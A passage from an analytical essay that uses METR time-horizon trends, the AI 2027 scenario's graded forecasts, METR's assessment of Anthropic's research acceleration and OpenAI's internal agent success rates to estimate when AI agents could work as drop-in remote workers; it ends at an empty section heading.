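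If growth has continued since March, the best 50% horizon in early December 2026 is about 38 hours at the slowest pace, 72 at the central pace and 126 at the fastest. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate would fit the slowest trend, with a doubling time of seven months, if it is a 50% horizon, but the fastest, with a doubling time of about three months, if it is an 80% horizon.

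### Which assumptions decide the date

The question can also be turned around, to find the longest horizon that each pace would produce by the end of 2027.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon at the end of 2027 | 80% horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 134 hours (over three weeks) | 34 hours (under a week) |
| 4 months | 660 hours (four months) | 165 hours (one month) |
| 89 days | 2,650 hours (16 months) | 660 hours (four months) |

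The trend supports Aschenbrenner's forecast if the recent pace holds. At four months per doubling, agents would complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time just before his deadline. At seven months per doubling, they would complete half of three-week projects but would not reliably complete week-long ones. Kokotajlo's requirement of one-year tasks at 80% would not be met in 2027 at any of the three paces.

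The date when the trend reaches a remote worker's time horizon depends about as much on the chosen task length and success rate as on the pace of doubling. Starting from a one-month task at 50% success and four months per doubling, raising the success rate to 80% delays the date by eight months. Slowing the doubling time to seven months delays it by ten, and lengthening the task to a year delays it by 14. Further measurements can narrow the uncertainty about pace, but they can't determine how long a remote worker's tasks should be or how often it may fail.

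The kind of task can matter more than any of these factors. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. If that ratio held for Claude Mythos Preview, its horizon on such tasks would have been 320 hours in March 2026, almost two working months. Redwood estimates that the horizon on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks, which would delay the dates by four to six months at the central pace. Naam's comparison with company data implies a far larger gap.

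By the one-month standard at 50% success, a remote worker that does only easily checked software work could therefore already exist. One that does whatever an AI company's own staff are working on would arrive later than the tables show.

### AI 2027's own horizon curve

Kokotajlo and colleagues published a graph of coding time horizons with their scenario, so the graph can be compared directly with METR's measurements. The comparison is complicated because the original graph contained an error and they have since described two other curves that also lead to the scenario's events.

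| Source of the figure | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Central curve of the authors' April 2025 model | About 3 working weeks (120 hours) |
| Graph originally published with the scenario | Tasks that take people months |
| Curve from the authors' newer model, set to the scenario's speed | About a year |
| METR's March 2026 measurement, doubling every 7 months | 10 hours |
| METR's March 2026 measurement, doubling every 4 months | 21 hours |
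| METR's March 2026 measurement, doubling every 89 days | 39 hours |

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the forecasts for 2025 with what happened. It gave each quantity a multiplier for the pace of progress, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. METR's 80% horizon scored 1.04 against the central curve and 0.66 against the misdrawn graph, after an adjustment for the move to TH1.1. The project suggested that the fairest score was between the two.

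The score of 1.04 supports the scenario less than it appears to, because the early measurements couldn't test the steep part of the curve, which produces a superhuman coder in March 2027. The curves grow faster than exponentially, so they stay close to an ordinary exponential at first and separate from it later. To get from four hours in March 2026 to the central curve's 120 hours by the end of December, the 80% horizon would have to double about every two months. None of METR's trend estimates is that fast. Even the fastest would leave the horizon at a third of the central curve's value, and the four-month pace would leave it at about a sixth.

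The newer model implies an even greater shortfall, because its curve at the scenario's speed reaches a one-year horizon by the end of 2026. The authors have therefore revised both how long a horizon they think the scenario's events require and when they expect AI to reach it. Whether a forecast looks on schedule or very late can depend on which version of its own curve is used.

### The grades for the whole scenario

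The authors graded the scenario's other forecasts as well as the time horizon. Overall, they estimated that the world had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace during 2025, and they thought most of the events it described had happened on time. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%.

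The authors averaged the grades within categories first so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 forecasts, would not dominate the overall figure. Without this step, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. One of the weakest grades was for AI's effect on the speed of software research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors said the grade was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the effect at the scenario's starting point, not because the effect had since grown more slowly than they expected.

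In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the project had dropped older forecasts from the evaluation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the clearest misses. It also reported that the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, in which China's government consolidates its AI projects, had mostly not come true.

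The scenario was published in April 2025 and places an automated coder in January 2027, 21 months later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months, until August 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months, until March 2028. These dates match the authors' estimates of mid-2027 and early 2028. The cheap remote worker, which the scenario places in July 2027, would arrive in April 2028 at 75% of the pace and in September 2028 at 65%. It would arrive before the end of 2027 only if the pace were at least 82% of the scenario's.

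A constant percentage is only a rough guide to the last part of the scenario, where automated research makes everything faster. The remote worker would come later than these dates if that feedback is weaker than the scenario assumes, and could come sooner if the feedback has started early. In its February grading, the AI Futures Project allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and expected the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes a year in the scenario, to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

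### The authors' revised dates

The authors moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. They also changed which milestone they emphasised, so the dates below do not all refer to the same one.

| Time of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
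| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 (all the authors) |
| November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

Time horizons were the main reason for the April revision. TH1.1 had shown faster growth, and the new models had stayed on the faster trend. Both forecasters had estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo reduced to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required from three years to one, which brought his forecast forward by about six months at his new doubling time.

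Kokotajlo's median forecast of mid-2028 for an automated coder is still earlier than steady doubling implies. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February 2026, almost 11 doublings short of his one-year threshold. At four months each, those doublings would end in autumn 2029. The AI Futures Project's model also allows for AI speeding up AI research and for doublings that get shorter over time. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's threshold and METR's recent trend but doubts these additions should therefore expect an automated coder in 2029.

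By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred a different measure, coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, until about May 2028.

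This method's advantage is a less uncertain threshold. The project's full model puts an automated coder's uplift at 32 instead of 20, but using that figure would delay the date by less than four months. The starting value is more uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low. With the other inputs unchanged, an automated coder would arrive in September 2027 if the starting uplift were 4, and in the spring of 2029 if it were 1.2.

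Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the inputs for each method.

The November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), went much further. It responded to a METR investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the historical rate. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The update converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which the scenario reaches five months later. In August, even the team's most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November.

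They then used several methods to estimate when AI would become a superhuman AI researcher, roughly meaning that a company would rather have only AI than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
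| Extending Anthropic's figures for the automation of its research | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

Requiring the full model to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made its dates later, because the runs that met both conditions were growing more slowly. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

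None of the five simpler methods extends METR's time horizons. Most depend on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, so their similar dates reflect shared evidence. That evidence is also of little use for judging how well AI works independently. According to passages of METR's report quoted by the blogger Zvi, METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's research gained mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

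The most relevant part of the November forecast is its 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. A drop-in remote worker requires much less than that, so the forecasters must think it is at least as likely by the same date. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, so they estimate what is technically possible, not what will happen.

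In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that the evidence favours earlier dates but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is an effort to slow development, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

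## Whether the doubling will continue through 2027

The argument's third premise is that the time horizon will keep doubling at its recent pace until the end of 2027. By then, the 80% horizon would be about one working month if it doubled every four months, under a week if it doubled every seven months, and over three working years if it doubled every two months. Forecasters who expect faster doubling mostly think AI is speeding up AI research. Those who expect slower doubling mostly think developers can't keep increasing computing power and training as quickly as they have since 2024.

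### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that AI is already speeding up the company's research. METR examined the claim from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

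Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount, records of spending on agents, and about 15 staff interviews. It refused a few requests and had the right to redact the report, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of what Anthropic removed, including the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

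The main published evidence of a speed-up is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimates that the overall pace has doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but it is very uncertain about that share and thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025.

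The 1.9 estimate depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Without them, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with that model. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace.

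METR said its estimate could be too high or too low. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information.

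The result surprised many forecasters. Zvi reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

The index doesn't measure time horizons, but if horizons have kept their past relationship to it, the doubling time at Anthropic has fallen from three or four months to about two. Kinniment and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 months on TH2 doesn't show this drop, but a line fitted over a long period changes little when the newest models are added.

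### Cotra's extrapolation

A day after METR's report, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies a much larger speed-up of Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her estimate has three steps.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms supplied a share s of its past growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then algorithms must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before to double the overall pace. That factor is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two-thirds. She estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

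Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product, a simple Cobb-Douglas function. On that assumption, making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same compute requires labour to become four to nine times as productive.

The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10, which is like giving every researcher at Anthropic ten days for each day that passes outside.

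She points out that Anthropic's staff say the newest internal model makes them about 12 times as productive. The match is weak support because the figure comes from informal polls on Slack. METR considered it very weak evidence, since respondents put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

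The result also depends heavily on the square root. Accelerating algorithmic progress 2.5-fold would require a 16-fold gain in labour productivity if labour accounted for a third of research progress, but only a fourfold gain if it accounted for two-thirds.

Cotra's forecast also assumes that the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up researchers, who then produce better models sooner. She says a naive extrapolation of this implies superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. A remote worker would then arrive before the end of 2027 on any reasonable threshold. This conclusion depends on every later model adding at least as much to research as the recent ones did, and METR's finding of a doubled pace doesn't establish that.

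### Doublings that get shorter

The time-horizon scale itself gives a separate argument for faster growth. If AI is going to match people on tasks of every length by some date, its horizon must become unlimited by then, so the doublings must get shorter. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction r, infinitely many doublings take D/r months in total. The table starts from an 80% horizon of four hours in mid-March 2026 and a first doubling of four months.

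| Reduction in length of each successive doubling | 80% horizon at the end of 2027 | Date of an unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165 hours (one month) | Never |
| 5% | 270 hours (under two months) | Late 2032 |
| 10% | 640 hours (four months) | Mid-2029 |
| 15% | 4,400 hours (over two years) | Mid-2028 |

The choice between 5% and 15% changes the result for 2027 by a factor of 16, and the measurements can't show which is right. Moss compared four growth curves and found that they fit the existing data about equally well.

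The doubling time could plausibly shorten as horizons grow, because someone who can plan and carry out a six-month project needs few new skills for a twelve-month one, whereas going from a ten-minute fix to a day's work requires planning, record-keeping and recovery from mistakes. This argument shows how the curve must behave if AI matches people by a given date, but it gives no independent reason to expect that to happen by then. It also doesn't show when the doubling time would start to shorten, so horizons could keep doubling at the same pace throughout 2027 and accelerate later.

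### Whether the feedback sustains itself

The compounding in Cotra's forecast requires each gain in capability to raise research output enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the effect must be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as progress that would continue to get faster even if developers stopped adding staff, compute and other outside inputs. It occurs when the product of three elasticities exceeds one, an elasticity being the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another:

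return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term at 6.5, from the relationship between models' training compute and their ECI scores. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if that upgrade alone had made its research 15% more productive.

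The observed return appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April 2026, which works out to 9% a point over those 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high. Labour is also only part of research effort. Under Cotra's assumption of equal weights, a fourfold gain in labour would double research effort, or about 4% a point.

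Feedback below the threshold can still make progress much faster. In the same model, if the product of the three terms, L, stays constant and staff and compute keep growing as before, progress eventually becomes 1/(1 − L) times as fast as it would be without the feedback. An L of 0.5 doubles the pace. The estimate of 9% a point gives an L of about 0.6 and a pace about 2.4 times as fast. METR's finding of a doubled pace is therefore compatible with feedback only half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. Horizons would then grow exponentially at a faster but steady rate, and growth would slow again if developers added staff and compute more slowly.

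The calibration is rough and predates METR's assessment. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also left out the economic feedback in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. Including it would make an acceleration easier to sustain. In a METR note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) write that they do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

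An acceleration could also be temporary. AI may improve some parts of model training much more than others, and the parts it improves least would then limit overall progress. Some improvements have a ceiling. For example, a low-level program that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only become twice as fast. The gains could also be confined to tasks whose results are easy to verify, which might lengthen METR's time horizons without bringing a general remote worker much closer.

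### Compute, training and spending

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the most explicit forecast of a slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, time horizons depend on effective compute, and researchers can improve algorithms only by running experiments, which also use compute. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of horizons. Whitfill et al. tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. They found that horizons rose fairly regularly with training compute, with signs of levelling off at the top, but they do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

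OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute will grow at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, the model forecasts a one-month 50% horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month 80% horizon seven years later than the trend suggests.

Those delays have little bearing on 2027 because compute growth is projected to slow only from about 2028. The forecast started from the old seven-month doubling time, and horizons have since grown faster, so they would pass more of the thresholds before compute growth slows. The model also assumes no feedback from AI labour. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against a strict link between the two, though compute for experiments may have grown faster.

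Compute could still limit the feedback sooner if research labour can't replace it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu examine whether compute and labour are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. In the extreme case, a laboratory with enough compute for only 100 experiments a week gains nothing from agents that propose 1,000. Cotra's square-root formula assumes a milder limit, under which more labour always helps but with diminishing effect. Cunningham and colleagues describe Whitfill and Wu's estimates as inconclusive, so the question remains unresolved.

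Reinforcement learning, which many researchers credit with much of the speed-up since 2024, faces a nearer limit. While it used a small share of training compute, developers could expand it with little extra compute. If it takes 1% of the total, they can do ten times as much by increasing the total by 9%, but once it takes half, they need 5.5 times the total. On this view, the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was partly a one-time gain, and doubling times should return towards seven months in 2026 or 2027. The figures for TH2 and for Anthropic's index don't show that slowdown, but another source of growth, such as AI's help with research, could have hidden it.

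Training on long tasks also takes a lot of compute. If compute rises in proportion to human time, one attempt at a one-month task uses as much as 167 attempts at one-hour tasks, and the developer may learn only whether it succeeded. Someone must also build each task and write a reliable check for it. METR struggles to do this for a few dozen long tasks, and training requires far more. Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI could help design these training environments. Developers would also need less training on the longest tasks if agents that learn to do day-long tasks can apply the same skills to longer ones.

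Rising spending may explain part of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in spending on staff, experiments or the compute that Anthropic's agents use while helping with research. Agents' share of research compute can rise very quickly, but only for a short time. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents already use a tenth of research compute, their share can grow at most tenfold more. Progress that came from raising this share would slow once the share stopped rising, even if the models kept improving.

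The money for such spending has grown rapidly. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Higher compute prices could offset some of this growth. Clark describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that compute may become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. Local opposition is another constraint. It contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

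These limits make a return to seven-month doublings possible in 2027. The slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth is the best documented of them, but it comes too late to cause that return. The reinforcement-learning limit or a deliberate decision to slow down could take effect in time.

### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. He proposed giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, common safety standards among laboratories in democratic countries, and global coordination. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump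 disagreed. Clark also describes a statement in which about 1,337 AI company employees asked the US government to help pace AI progress.

METR's assessment period included the six weeks after Amodei's essay, and its report describes no slowdown at Anthropic. One of the unreleased models finished training in September or October. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gave it a commercial reason to keep improving its products.

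A short pause would hardly change the forecast, because it delays the trend by about its own length. If horizons double every four months, a one-month pause would lose a quarter of a doubling. A six-month pause would lose one and a half doublings and reduce the 80% horizon at the end of 2027 from about a month to about a week and a half. If only some developers pause, the best horizon keeps growing at whichever company continues. An agreement to delay releases without slowing research would affect only the horizons that outsiders can measure.

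### Observations in 2027 that would tell the cases apart

Horizon growth over the whole of 2027 is the most direct test, and it avoids disputes about the starting value. METR would need to measure it on a single task set that includes enough tasks the best agents can't complete. The table lists the growth and other results expected in each case.

| Observation | Growth slows | Recent pace continues | Growth keeps speeding up |
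|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon growth during 2027 | About 3-fold | About 8-fold | 64-fold or more |
| Doubling time | Returns towards 7 months | Stays near 4 months | Falls below 2 months and keeps falling |
| Gain in research effort per ECI point | Well below 15% | Below 15% | Above 15% |
| Effect of slower growth in compute and staff | Progress slows too | Progress slows too | Progress continues to get faster |

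If the doubling time fell to two months and stayed there, the horizon would grow 64-fold in a year. That would fit the amplified but steady growth in Cunningham and colleagues' model, so a 64-fold increase in 2027 would not prove that the feedback sustains itself. Comparing the first half of the year with the second would be more informative, because the doubling time must keep falling if Cotra's extrapolation is right.

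Public models may be a misleading guide to whether the doubling continues if companies keep their best systems in-house. Another assessment with the access METR had in 2026 could show whether Anthropic's pace has stayed at twice the old rate, risen or fallen. In Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, quoted by Zvi, Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027, and near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Missing the mid-2027 date by a wide margin would weaken the case for compounding.

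The gain per ECI point is harder to observe because staff surveys are unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues recommend a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. They also ask companies to publish how they split their research budgets between staff, experiments and agents, which would help show how much of the speed-up comes from rising spending.

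Evidence from outside the companies is also useful, because benchmark scores can improve faster than performance on the work they represent. In August 2026, METR published an analysis by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of whether AI had accelerated discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Repeating the analysis at the end of 2027 would show whether faster progress on Anthropic's index had also produced more discoveries.

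## Test tasks compared with real software and research work

METR measures time horizons on tasks written for testing, but a drop-in remote worker would do a company's own tasks. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for agents on work assigned by the companies' own researchers. These rates imply 80% horizons of a few minutes, while METR's trend gives several hours. How much this gap delays the forecast date depends on its cause.

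### What a test task leaves out

METR's tasks have a clear goal and include everything a newcomer needs to reach it, and a program checks whether the result is good enough. Lee, in Understanding AI, describes most AI benchmarks the same way, but writes that tasks at work depend on one another, involve other people and have goals that change.

Each of these features removes part of a real job. Suppose a manager asks an engineer to make a nightly data job more reliable. The engineer must find out which failures matter and to whom, learn why colleagues built it that way, and decide when it is reliable enough. A test version would describe one bug, supply the relevant files and run a check at the end, which leaves out most of these decisions even if the code is the same.

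Automatic scoring also affects what models learn, because developers train them by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Any task that a program can grade can therefore become a training exercise. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledges that this makes gradable tasks likely to overstate performance on real work. To avoid this, METR would need to build more realistic tasks than the laboratories use for training, which it considers hard.

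Epoch AI found evidence consistent with this. Progress sped up on three measures, which mainly cover programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their efforts and programs can check the answers. It found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML, where models have no external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

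Passing an automatic check can also be easier than satisfying a colleague. METR reported in March 2026 that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software fixes, would not be good enough to merge into a project's main code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists this finding among its work on the limits of benchmarks.

### OpenAI's figures for its own research

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

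Success depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reported success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives OpenAI's figures for answering technical questions and building training environments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the rates for three broader categories between August and October.

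| Work given to agents | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

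The rates differ by up to 54 percentage points between kinds of work, but the October rates differ by only 11 between the two task lengths. An employer would therefore learn more about an agent's chances from the kind of work than from whether it would take a person three hours or six. Some of the difference between kinds of work may still come from length, because answering a question usually takes less time than writing a serving system.

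These rates aren't directly measured in the way METR's are, because METR timed people on most of its tasks, while OpenAI estimated both the length of each task and the result. OpenAI explained in September that it used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that examines records of researchers' sessions and judges whether the agent they used succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would need, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated its method for the November report, but the time bands still rest on estimated human effort, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes.

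Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes agents look better than they are. Whether a program runs is easier to classify than whether an experiment was worth running. If agents do worse on work that is hard to judge, the published success rates are too high for research work as a whole.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as models improve. If they get better at picking tasks that suit agents, the success rate rises even when the model stays the same. If they delegate harder tasks, a better model can have the same success rate as its predecessor. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The data also exclude tasks that researchers kept for themselves.

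In the six months covered by the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting those successes would more than double the unaided success rate for that period. Human help also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, even though its agents failed most half-day tasks when working alone. The intern works under human direction, while Aschenbrenner's remote worker would complete its project independently.

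Researchers use the agents heavily despite the failures. Between May and October, the median researcher's use rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per day, each equal to eight hours of continuous running. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest, and over a tenth ran at least 16. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model.

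The people polled found the agent more useful to them than an engineer would be, but they were experts who could direct it and notice its mistakes, and they worked for the company that makes it. Their answers don't show that a remote worker already exists, even though the alternative in the poll was a human colleague. A manager who wants to hand over a project and return weeks later needs an agent that can work without that supervision.

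### A rough fit to OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's figures can look like fast progress or almost none, depending on the success rate a reader requires. The author's own fit of METR's success-duration curve to the two bands, given below, shows why.

The calculation places each band at its geometric midpoint, which is 2 hours 50 minutes for two-to-four-hour tasks and 5 hours 39 minutes for four-to-eight-hour tasks. These midpoints are exactly one doubling apart, so the slope is simply the difference between the two log-odds. In March, the log-odds were −1.21 and −1.90, a slope of 0.69. In October, they were −0.16 and −0.62, a slope of 0.46. Working back from the shorter band gives the 50% horizon:

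March: 170 minutes ÷ 2^(1.21/0.69) ≈ 50 minutes

October: 170 minutes ÷ 2^(0.16/0.46) ≈ 2.2 hours

At these slopes, the 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon in March and about an eighth in October, so it rose only from 13 minutes to 16. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent pace, but the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double at its measured growth rate.

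The two results differ because agents improved more on the longer tasks. Their odds of success rose 2.9-fold on two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6-fold on four-to-eight-hour ones. When the fit extends this pattern to shorter tasks, the estimated success rate on a 15-minute task rises only from 77% to 81%.

But the 80% horizon of 15 minutes is far outside both bands, so small errors in the percentages change it a lot. If October's rate for the longer band had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. At 38%, it would be under seven minutes, and agents would seem to have become worse since March. The 50% horizon would stay between 2 and 2.4 hours either way.

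An equally reasonable fit, which gives March and October the same slope, removes the difference. Barry's best-predicting curve also gave every model the same slope. Using the average of the two slopes reproduces all four of OpenAI's percentages to within 1.5 points.

| Fit and success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes, 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
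| Separate slopes, 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Same slope, 50% | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| Same slope, 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With the same slope, both horizons quadruple in seven months. That is a doubling time of 3.5 months, close to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured on TH2. Extrapolating to 80% success on a one-month task gives early 2029 with the same slope and about 2041 with separate slopes. Four percentages are too few to settle which fit is right, but they do show that agents' success on real work of several hours improved quickly in 2026, and that the 50% horizon was then around two hours.

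### Naam's comparison with the benchmark

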